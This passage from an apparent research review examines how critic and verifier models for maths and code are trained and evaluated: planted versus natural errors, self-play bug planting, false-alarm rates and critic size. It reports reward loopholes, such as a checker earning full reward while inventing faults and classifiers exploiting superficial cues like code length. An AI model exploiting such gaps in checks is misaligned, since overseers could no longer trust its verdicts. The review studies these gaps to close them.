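Natural errors from a single model were almost as useful as a mixture from seven. In smaller trials with 10,000 examples and reference solutions, Tang and colleagues used solutions from only one of their seven models at a time. Correction accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points whichever model they used, including one with 1.5 billion parameters.

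The comparison tests only one way of planting errors. OpenAI's contractors tried to discard errors that were too easy, but Tang and colleagues don't report doing so. Planting an error also leaves the original solution available as a reference, which they didn't use. The paper doesn't give the proportion of faulty solutions in the planted training set. That proportion probably explains little of the gap, because changing the mix of right and wrong solutions in the smaller trials lowered accuracy by no more than 1.7 points.

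### When lifelike errors aren't enough

Training on simple planted errors may prepare a model poorly for natural ones, and making the planted errors more realistic doesn't always fix this. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) matched planted errors closely to the models' own mistakes but still had little success in teaching the models to self-correct. Their study involved no separate critic; each model had to notice and fix mistakes in its own working.

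The researchers trained three open-weight models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to solve four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the worked examples, they chose one to four steps and inserted a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before each. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but training ignored their predictions of the wrong step.

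Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes models make in multiplication, then wrote a program to plant six kinds of error, such as missed carries and wrong digits. To check how well it covered real mistakes, they collected incorrect model solutions and used the program to generate 10,000 errors for each step where a model went wrong. The model's exact mistake appeared among the generated errors in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model.

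Yet training on these errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third. The models had learned to spot planted errors but mostly missed natural ones, which the researchers took from copies of the same models trained only on correct examples. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The Qwen model did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of those failures, it repeated the original mistake.

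Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its type. Their program could plant a missed carry at any addition, whereas a model misses carries where its own calculation tends to go wrong. If it calculates the step again, it may get the same wrong answer. Sudoku gives this view some support. Checking a move there is much easier than finding one, so the difficulty of checking can't explain the failure.

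A critic that shares a base model with the generator, as CTRL's does, could have the same blind spots. A critic built from a different model might share fewer of them, but the study doesn't test this. The study also used very small models, and larger ones may generalise better from planted errors.

In early experiments, Wu and colleagues also prompted language models to plant the errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible mistakes, much as in SCRIT.

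### Drift in code repair

For code, a test suite can confirm that a planted bug breaks a program, but it can't show whether anyone would have written that bug. Choi and colleagues studied how this affects repair by training one model both to plant bugs and to fix them. In their basic version of self-play, the planter earned the full reward of 1 for a bug that the fixer repaired in a quarter to three quarters of its attempts. The planter lost 0.2 if all the attempts succeeded or all failed, and 1 if the bug was invalid.

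The researchers tested the fixer on 127 programming tasks, each with four faulty programs from different sources. Annotators created the first by making one to four small changes to a correct solution, and the second by editing a language model's failed attempt. The other two were unedited failures by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model they were training, and gpt-oss-20b, a stronger open-weight model. Only the unedited programs contain purely natural errors, although Choi and colleagues describe the first kind as human-written bugs.

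During self-play, the fixer at first improved on bugs from all the sources and then got worse, particularly on the two sources that involved annotators. Choi and colleagues attribute the decline to the planter drifting towards bugs that were hard to fix but unrealistic, and the fixer adapting to them.

The proposed remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses a reference set of 900 bugs drawn equally from the four sources, all from tasks outside the test. The planter gets a higher reward if its edits resemble those in the reference set, and the fixer sometimes trains on the reference bugs directly. The table gives the share of bugs each model fixed, using model versions chosen on a separate validation set.

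| Training | Planted by annotators | Model failures edited by annotators | Qwen's natural errors | gpt-oss's natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Fixer only, with reference bugs | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% |
| Basic self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Anchored, human references only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| Anchored, model references only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
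| Anchored, all references | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Basic self-play helped a little with natural errors, and anchoring helped much more. Adding the reference bugs to the fixer's training, as in the fixer-only model, raised basic self-play's average fix rate only from 29.1% to 29.5%, so including real examples doesn't by itself account for the gain. Rewarding similarity alone raised the rate to 30.9%, and doing both raised it to 36.1%. With 127 tasks, small differences in the table could be chance, but repairs of Qwen's errors rose from 11 to 27. The results were similar with a second base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and as few as 50 reference bugs were enough for some improvement.

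The untrained model fixed more than half of the annotators' planted bugs but only about 7% of the natural errors. Stronger models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of the planted bugs, but 44.9% and 50.4% of the errors in the two natural sets. One likely reason is that a planted bug is a small change to a correct program, while a model's failed program may be wrong throughout because the model misunderstood the task. In OpenAI's data, by contrast, natural errors were easier to find than planted ones. OpenAI tested finding bugs rather than fixing them, but the choice of examples also matters. Raters had already noticed OpenAI's natural errors, whereas Choi and colleagues selected programs that failed tests.

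### Better ways of planting bugs

Self-play SWE-RL, which also trains a model for repair, shows how much the planter's instructions can matter. Wei and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first was the plain request that had led to one-line bugs, such as changing a variable's starting value from 0 to 1. The second told the planter to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. The third alternated between such removals and undoing changes from the project's history, which brings back code that developers had replaced. The model improved with all three, most with the third and least with the plain request.

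The system also turned the solver's failed repairs into new bugs for the solver to fix. Wei and colleagues compare these to the bugs that developers write unintentionally. Because these bugs are close to natural errors, planted bugs can't account for all of the improvement.

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), which also concerns repair, reports judgments of how realistic its planted bugs are. An agent explored a working machine-learning project and introduced faults, and the researchers kept a set of changes only if the program then crashed or its performance fell by clearly more than its normal variation. A language model judge rated nearly half of the bugs it assessed 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism. A human expert considered 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in professional code.

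These ratings show that an agent can plant believable bugs, but the check was small, with one expert and 30 bugs. Plausible bugs also may not match the mistakes language models make. Many of the planted bugs came with a code comment justifying the change. Such comments might mislead a programmer, but a model trained on enough of them might learn to treat them as a sign of a bug. Across all the models tested, the bugs with the highest realism scores were the hardest to fix. These were typically poor modelling choices that lowered performance without causing an obvious fault in the code.

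*BuggyMLE* also provides some of the best evidence that training on planted bugs can help with real ones. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on planted machine-learning bugs and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects.

| Training on planted bugs | Real issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| Imitation of successful repairs only | 18.3% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, easy bugs | 17.0% |
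| Imitation and reinforcement learning, hard bugs | 22.0% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, all levels | 33.0% |

Reinforcement learning on the full range of bugs raised the score from 18.3% to 33.0%. Better handling of the coding tools can't explain most of this gain, because imitation had already raised the share of successful tool calls from 75.5% to 95.1% while the model resolved fewer issues. It is less certain that the range of difficulty was decisive, because the model trained on all levels also had about three to five times as many repairs to imitate as the other two models.

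### Misleading success on real bugs

A good score on real bugs doesn't prove that a model has learned to recognise faults. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, showed this for classifiers, which label code as faulty or sound without explaining why. They generated 4,275 pairs of faulty and repaired Java methods from real examples and tested classifiers on real bugs.

Classifiers that saw one method at a time were barely better than chance at ranking faulty methods above repaired ones, scoring between 0.55 and 0.64 where guessing gives 0.5. Training on real bugs instead of generated ones made little difference, so the generated bugs were not the main problem. The researchers suggest that a single method may not provide enough context.

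The two classifiers that Eslamloo and Roy fine-tuned on generated pairs picked the faulty version 70.4% and 74.8% of the time when shown both versions. Always picking the shorter version was right 84.7% of the time, because repairs usually add code. On the 36 pairs where the repair added no code, both classifiers fell to about chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose correctly in more than 94% of these pairs, so the faults were recognisable. Similarly, if planted and natural errors share a superficial clue, a critic rewarded only for its verdict could learn that clue, and its score on natural errors would still rise.

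### Why SCRIT and Self-Play Critic disagree

Chen and colleagues' Self-Play Critic is the main counterexample to SCRIT. Its critic was also trained on errors planted by a model, but self-play improved its verdicts on natural errors by 6.9 points.

Both results can be right if the quality of the planted errors matters. Tang and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model to plant errors and got simple, repetitive ones. Chen and colleagues trained their error-planting model on natural errors labelled by people, then kept a planted error only if the solver never recovered from it. That filter would have removed many of the obvious slips that dominated SCRIT's data. This explanation is an inference that neither paper tested.

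The two projects also graded critiques differently. In SCRIT's comparison, the model wrote critiques of planted errors without help, and the critic then learned to imitate them, so it could also pick up any misdescriptions of the errors. Self-Play Critic rewarded a verdict only if it was right, so its critic could have improved even if the errors it trained on were fairly ordinary. SCRIT's model had 72 billion parameters and was tested on its corrections, while Self-Play Critic's had 7 billion and was tested on its verdicts on single steps.

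One of Wei and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on part of the explanation. When they replaced the planter's difficulty-based reward with one that checked only whether the bug was valid, the repair model did almost as well. Adjusting a bug's difficulty may therefore matter less than the variety and realism of the bugs, which the change of instructions did improve. But their planter and solver were the same model, so the planter kept changing as the solver learned, even without the difficulty-based reward. Self-Play Critic's filter is also stricter than theirs.

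### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would train three critics from one base model on one set of problems, changing only the source of the errors:

- natural errors, from several models' failed attempts at the problems;
- prompted errors, which a general-purpose model plants on request, as in SCRIT;
- errors from a trained planter, kept only if they defeat a solver, as in Self-Play Critic.

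Natural model errors would be easy to collect for problems with an answer key or a test suite, as SCRIT's large collection of wrong solutions shows. For *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in 8,808 programs because they considered it infeasible to gather natural errors at scale, partly for lack of access to codebases, which is a real obstacle for private software.

Each critic would need the same number of examples, the same proportion of correct solutions and the same training method. The model writing the training critiques should always have a correct solution to consult, which for planted errors could be the solution before the change. Otherwise, a difference between the critics could again come from the help that model had rather than from the source of the errors.

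All the test errors should be natural and come from models that supplied none of the training data. People would mark the first wrong step in each solution and judge whether the critique explained it correctly. The test should also include correct solutions, so that a critic can't do well by rejecting everything. Results by error type would show whether a critic had stopped looking for types that were rare in its training data, as CriticGPT did. With 2,000 faulty solutions, the sampling error on each critic's detection rate would be about 1.1 points, small enough to detect a gap like the 6.1-point one in SCRIT.

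If the critic trained on the planter's errors did as well as the one trained on natural errors, and the critic trained on prompted errors did worse, poor planting would best explain SCRIT's result. If both critics trained on planted errors did worse than the one trained on natural errors, even careful planting would lack something that natural errors provide. If all three did equally well, the unaided critiques in SCRIT's comparison would probably explain its result. A second run could separate the effect of realism from that of difficulty by using only errors that the untrained critic misses equally often.

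## How often do critics report errors that are not there?

Open critics still raise many false alarms. Self-Play Critic, for example, rejects about a quarter of the correct steps in one test, so most of its error reports would be wrong in work with few errors. Most open projects measure only a critic's verdicts, so they can miss invented errors in critiques that reach the right verdict.

### Why longer critiques contain more false alarms

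Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. They compare this pattern to the trade-off between precision, the share of a critic's complaints that are true, and recall, the share of real errors that it catches.

Longer critiques are more likely to contain a false alarm. If each comment independently has a 20% chance of being false, a critique with two comments has a 36% chance of containing at least one false alarm, and one with five comments has a 67% chance. OpenAI's raters marked only whether a critique contained any false alarms, so longer critiques look worse even if each comment is equally reliable.

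McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings for each balance and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

OpenAI developed a method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that can adjust the balance between finding real errors and reporting false ones, with no need to retrain the critic. It searches over candidate critiques, and most of CriticGPT's reported results use it. The method relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, which quote a passage from the answer and then comment on it.

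1. The program writes the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The critic produces four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each surviving critique if it contains no quotation, then opens a new quotation. The critic now has to find something else to criticise, and writes four continuations of each critique.
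4. The program repeats the scoring and extension until it has completed four rounds.
5. From the critiques of all four rounds, the program picks the one with the highest total of reward score + b × number of quoted passages, where b is a bonus for each comment.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, so the program chooses from 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 candidates. These include the shorter critiques from early rounds, so if a later round adds only an invented problem, the program can still choose a version without it.

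A larger bonus per comment favors critiques with more comments. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.5, and one with five comments has a score of 0.9. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.4. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 2.4 to 2.1. OpenAI tried four bonuses, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments per critique, and used the one that averaged four for most of its results.

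The search can't remove a false claim that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model learned from raters who sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim was true. Precision also depends on the critic. When OpenAI applied the same search to ordinary ChatGPT, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and false alarms than ChatGPT but far more than human reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues concede that the absolute rate was "still quite high".

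### Correct steps that Self-Play Critic rejects

Open projects in mathematics usually test a critic on both correct and incorrect work. The critic's false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Chen and colleagues report results for SPC on both correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 24.1% | 81.6% |
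| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.3% | 66.6% |
| SPC, round 0 (supervised start) | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| SPC, round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% |
| SPC, round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The prompted Qwen model catches more wrong steps than the finished SPC, but only because it rejects most of the steps it is given. Yet the same model passed most correct solutions in Yang and colleagues' test, which used different problems and prompts and asked for the first error in a whole solution instead of a verdict on one step. A model's tendency to approve or object therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the prompt.

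The first round of self-play made SPC catch more errors but also reject more correct steps. Over both rounds, the share of correct steps it accepted on this test rose by 7.0 points, while the share of wrong steps it caught rose by 2.7 points.

Half the steps in the test were wrong, which makes SPC's complaints look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Let p be the share of steps that are wrong, r the share of wrong steps that the critic catches and f the share of correct steps that it rejects. The share of its complaints that are justified is

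p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

SPC flags 76.9% of wrong steps (r) and 25.2% of correct ones (f). In the test, about 75% of the steps it flagged were wrong. If only one step in ten were wrong, then among 1,000 steps SPC would flag 77 of the 100 wrong ones and 227 of the 900 correct ones, so only about 25% of the flagged steps would be wrong. For the prompted Qwen model, the figure would be 11%, hardly better than the 10% expected from flagging steps at random. If one step in a hundred were wrong, the figure for SPC would be only 3%.

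If one step in ten is wrong, SPC's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 25.2% to about 8.5%, while it still caught as many errors, for half of its complaints to be justified. Its approvals are more useful. It would accept 696 of every 1,000 steps, and only about 3% of those would be wrong, compared with 10% before the check.

Results were worse on DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1. SPC accepted 68.2% of the correct steps and caught 52.8% of the wrong ones. If one step in ten were wrong, only about 16% of the steps it flagged would actually contain errors.

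These rates may still be good enough when a model uses the critiques. Chen and colleagues had a generator rewrite each step that SPC rejected, up to five times before moving on. A false alarm then mostly wastes computation, although the rewritten step can also be worse. With SPC, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 83.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.0% without it.

### Right answers that CTRL spoils

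For code, Xie and colleagues measured how often a critique led the generator to break a working program. Before any critique, 7.88% of the programs for CodeContests were correct.

| Source of the critique | Correct programs spoiled, as a share of all problems | As a share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.82% | 23% |
| CTRL after supervised fine-tuning | 3.03% | 38% |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 0.85% | 11% |

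The paper defines its measure as a share of the programs that were correct at first, but the figures add up only if they are shares of all problems. With the finished critic, 4.73% of programs went from wrong to right and 0.85% went from right to wrong. Adding that net gain to the initial pass rate of 7.88% gives the reported pass rate of 11.76%.

Reinforcement learning reduced the share of spoiled programs by almost three quarters compared with the first stage of training. After five rounds of criticism, the share was still 0.85%, compared with 2.42% when the untrained model criticised its own work. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4o as the generator. After one critique, 2.55% of programs were spoiled with CTRL as the critic, 3.88% with the untrained critic and 1.94% when GPT-4o criticised itself.

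Counting spoiled programs can miss false alarms, because the generator may ignore a false complaint or respond with a harmless change. The count also excludes false claims about programs that were already wrong, such as the one in CTRL's critique of the substring-counting program.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's check on reported faults

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tackled invented faults more directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. When checking a proof, the model explains any faults it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

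The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They first rewarded the checker for a score close to the human one. If s is the human score and s′ the checker's, this reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A checker that correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 earns this reward in full, even if every fault it describes is imaginary. Rewards based only on verdicts, such as SPC's, have the same weakness.

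To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the checker's analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. It gives the analysis 0 if all the reported faults are false and 1 if the analysis has no mistakes. Other analyses get 0.5, such as those where only some of the reported faults are false or the score doesn't fit the faults.

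The checker's new reward is the product of R_score, this mark and a term that checks the format. The rewards below are for a proof that deserves 0, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Faults the checker reports | Its score for the proof | R_score | Meta-verifier's mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One real and one invented | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
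| Only invented faults | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why the reward needs both parts. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only R_score penalises a checker for approving bad work. A checker that reports one fatal flaw and misses three others can still earn the full reward. The formula therefore favours short, safe lists of faults, unlike OpenAI's bonus, which favours longer ones.

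The average quality mark for the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. An imperfect analysis loses 0.5 or 1, so the share of imperfect analyses must have fallen from 15–30% to 4–8%. But the meta-verifier awarded these marks, and the checker was trained to earn high marks from it, so human judges might have found a smaller improvement. The average also includes analyses that report no faults, which can't contain a false alarm.

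Shao and colleagues also used the two models to label new proofs. The checker analysed each proof many times. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier reviewed it several times, and the analysis counted only if most reviews confirmed its findings. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score that any analysis had given a proof, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and it replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

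In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train a checker for university-level proofs. Most of their roughly 2,000 expert-labelled proofs contained errors, which could have taught the checker to reject too many proofs. They therefore had models repair faulty proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples.

### What people find when they check the complaints

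OpenAI measured how often people found nitpicks or false alarms in CriticGPT's critiques. Nobody appears to have published such figures for an open critic trained to write critiques. The closest evidence comes from general-purpose models that researchers prompted to check proofs.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check each proof several times and rejected the proof if any check found a fault. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but also raised the share of valid proofs it rejected from 8% to 15%. The researchers then read some of these apparent false alarms.

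| Model | Serious error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (open-weight) | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The samples are small, and they show what kinds of complaints the models made, not how often they made them. Still, most of the stronger models' "false alarms" pointed to real errors, while 18 of the 20 from the small open-weight model were nonsense. Mistaken labels may also explain some of SPC's apparent false alarms, but probably not most of them, because SPC is smaller than any of these models.

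*AdvancedMathBench* tests newer open-weight models on 888 proofs that experts had analysed in full. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Open-weight model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% |
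| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

The models that rejected more invalid proofs also rejected more valid ones. In about a fifth of its correct rejections, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsound reasons, either reporting errors that were not there or missing the errors that mattered. Another model checked the reasons against the experts' analyses, and it agreed with human judges 96.7% of the time. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated automatic checks had disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than on ordinary proofs.

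For code, Trębacz and colleagues had people judge review comments on recent changes to open-source projects, but the comments came from OpenAI's own models. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the whole repository and the ability to run code reduced the false alarms, and special training reduced them further. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a model combine several reviews of the same change and discard the points it considered wrong. This improved F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 43.67%.

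It isn't always clear what counts as a false alarm in code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of software patches. Most of their false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shared, so the complaint might be mistaken or the official fix might have the same weakness. A review's verdict also doesn't always reflect the problems it identifies. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 faulty patches, although its reviews named the defect in 16 of them.

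### Can readers ignore false alarms?

One argument for long critiques is that readers can discard a false complaint but can't act on a bug the critique leaves out. OpenAI's contractors often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments when they used its critiques as drafts. But McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

Readers can discard a false complaint only if they recognise it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts notice the errors of an AI judge of teaching videos, a very different task from reviewing code. The experts disagreed with only 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the judge's output, and with 51% of the planted false positives. But the errors rarely misled them. They revised 21% of the 312 ratings they gave where the judge was wrong, and 17% of those revisions, about 11 ratings, were misdirected.

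Even a false alarm that misleads nobody takes time to check. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where P is a probability and C a cost. Suppose a quarter of a critic's comments are right, as with SPC when one step in ten is wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. Even if false alarms do no further harm, a real finding must save more than 20 minutes to make the comments worth reading. If each false alarm costs another five minutes in needless changes, a real finding must save more than 35.

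Some complaints also take more effort to check than others. A programmer can quickly test a complaint that comes with an input on which the program fails, but needs specialist knowledge to judge CriticGPT's objections to the encryption program. Long lists of complaints are therefore easier to justify when a test suite or another model can check each one. People who have to check the complaints themselves need higher precision, and OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall to make its later code reviewer more precise. Programmers at the company change their code in response to 52.7% of that reviewer's comments, although a comment they ignore isn't necessarily false.

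False alarms can do more lasting harm when a critic helps produce training data. Occasional invented bugs may partly cancel out over thousands of ratings. But if a critic repeatedly flags the same harmless habit as an error and raters believe it, the reward model will learn to penalise that habit. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that such consistent biases could make the trained model worse, even if the critic also removes some human errors.

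## Do the gains hold in smaller models?

Training improves both small and large critics, and in some projects the small ones improve more. But a small critic finds fewer errors than a large one with similar training, and it usually does little to help a much stronger generator. The main exception is a critic with 8 billion parameters that helped a coding agent solve 37.6% of its tasks, up from 21.6%.

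A small critic can improve a lot in training and still miss many errors. DeepCritic's 7-billion-parameter model gained 33 points in training but missed almost half the errors in olympiad-level solutions. Whether a critic can help a larger generator also depends on how many mistakes the generator makes and how well it uses the critic's feedback.

### OpenAI's critics at several sizes

McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes, all from the GPT-4 family. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the trained critics to prompted ChatGPT across the range of sizes, and the trained critics missed fewer bugs. Even without critic training, larger models missed fewer bugs than smaller ones. Extending that trend, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT running without its search.

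The paper calls this a naive extrapolation. It probably overstates the benefit of the training, because it covers only planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on, and this version did relatively worse on natural ones. The paper also gives no absolute model sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether the smallest critic is similar to an open model with 7 billion parameters.

Classifier scores were a poor guide to how well critics performed, even though a model that can't tell whether code is faulty seems unlikely to explain the fault. The poor results of the study's small classifiers are therefore weak evidence about critics of any size.

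### SCRIT from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with SCRIT, which teaches a critic from critiques written with a reference solution at hand.

| Parameters | F1 before training | F1 after | Correction accuracy before | Correction accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Not reported | 12.5 | Not reported | 41.7% |
| 7 billion | Not reported | 29.9 | Not reported | 51.2% |
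| 32 billion | 35.8 | 41.5 | 53.9% | 56.5% |
| 72 billion | 37.8 | 45.1 | 53.0% | 58.3% |

The smallest critic was close to useless at locating errors. Its F1 averaged only 12.5, and F1 can't be lower than the worse of the critic's accuracies on wrong and right solutions, so it must have failed on nearly all of one kind or the other. Its correction accuracy looks much better, perhaps because it sometimes solved the problem from scratch.

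Tang and colleagues give no scores for the two smallest models before training, so their results don't show how much SCRIT helped those models. The rise from 12.5 to 45.1 shows that larger models are better critics after training, but they would probably be better without it too. Tang and colleagues also don't say whether the smaller models were trained on their own critiques or on those of the 72-billion-parameter model. If the smaller models were trained on their own, poor training data could account for part of their low scores.

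Training raised F1 by 5.7 and about 7 points at the two larger sizes. The trained 32-billion-parameter critic beat the untrained 72-billion-parameter model on both measures.

Other projects measured 7-billion-parameter critics before and after training. After training, DeepCritic's model scored well above its 72-billion-parameter teacher, and Self-Play Critic's model gained about 15 points. These tests score critics differently from SCRIT's, so the results can't fill the gaps in the table, but they show that models of this size can learn a lot.

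### Similar training at different sizes

Xi and colleagues applied Critique-RL, which rewards both correct verdicts and successful repairs, to models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the generator's accuracy with no critic, with a critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and with the finished critic. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Benchmark and model size | No critic | Fine-tuned critic | Critique-RL |
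|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3 billion | 36.9% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K, 3 billion | 66.0% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| AQuA, 3 billion | 50.0% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| AQuA, 7 billion | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped about as much at 3 billion parameters as at 7 billion. Compared with the fine-tuned critics, the finished critics raised the generator's accuracy by an average of 7.1 points at the smaller size and 7.3 at the larger. Their verdicts improved by 11.8 and 12.7 points. However, the generator and critic always started from the same base model, so the larger critics were also paired with more capable generators.

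Model family may matter more than a difference of a few billion parameters. Critique-RL raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.7 points with Llama3.2-3B, compared with 9.9 points with the Qwen model of the same size.

*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains more specialised critics, which check whether a mathematical problem has been translated correctly into Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, but someone first has to translate the problem into it. A translation can run without errors and still state a different problem, for example because it leaves out a condition. The critic compares the translation with the original, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The test has 250 correct translations and 250 incorrect ones.

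| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of the best trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.6% | 87.0% |

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest gained the most, but much of its gain didn't come from training on criticism. The researchers also trained the models on three examples of general mathematics and code for each example of criticism. When they fine-tuned on criticism alone, accuracy rose by 3.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.8 at 14 billion, and fell by 2.0 at 32 billion.

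The Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering, gained almost nothing. The unchanged score for Qwen3-8B may be a misprint, since the paper's separate figures for correct and incorrect translations imply a score of 81.0% after training. Even so, gains of 1.2 to 1.4 points amount to six or seven translations out of 500 and could easily be due to chance.

Training did change the kinds of mistakes the largest Qwen3 model made. After training, the model caught 85.6% of the bad translations, up from 75.2%, but wrongly rejected 11.6% of the good ones, up from 4.0%. That may be a good trade for someone who wants a clean collection of translations, but it would be a poor one for someone who has to read every complaint the model makes.

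### Helping a stronger generator

A critic may not need to be as capable as the generator. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that criticism is easier for a weak model than solving a problem or judging the final answer. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as a missing condition or an unchecked special case, and the stronger model can use its own knowledge to work out the rest. If this is right, small critics could stay useful as generators improve, as scalable oversight requires.

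CTRL offers some support, because its 32-billion-parameter critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it trained with. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the result doesn't establish whether the critic can help a larger generator.

Xi and colleagues tested a clear difference in size, pairing 7-billion-parameter critics with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

| Critic | 500 MATH problems | TheoremQA |
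|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuned only | 79.2% | 21.6% |
| CTRL's method | 79.4% | 21.5% |
| Critique-RL | 80.3% | 23.5% |

TheoremQA contains university-level questions that require a theorem from mathematics, science or finance. Critique-RL added only 1.2 and 2.1 points, and CTRL's method added almost nothing. Critique-RL had added 12.7 points on MATH with a generator of its own size. The larger generator made fewer mistakes on MATH, and the rest were presumably harder to find. The smaller generator had also practised revising its answers.

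On TheoremQA, the generator still got nearly 79% of answers wrong, but the critic couldn't recognise enough of these mistakes. Its verdicts were right 46.6% of the time, twice as often as the fine-tuned critic's, though still less often than if it had rejected every answer.

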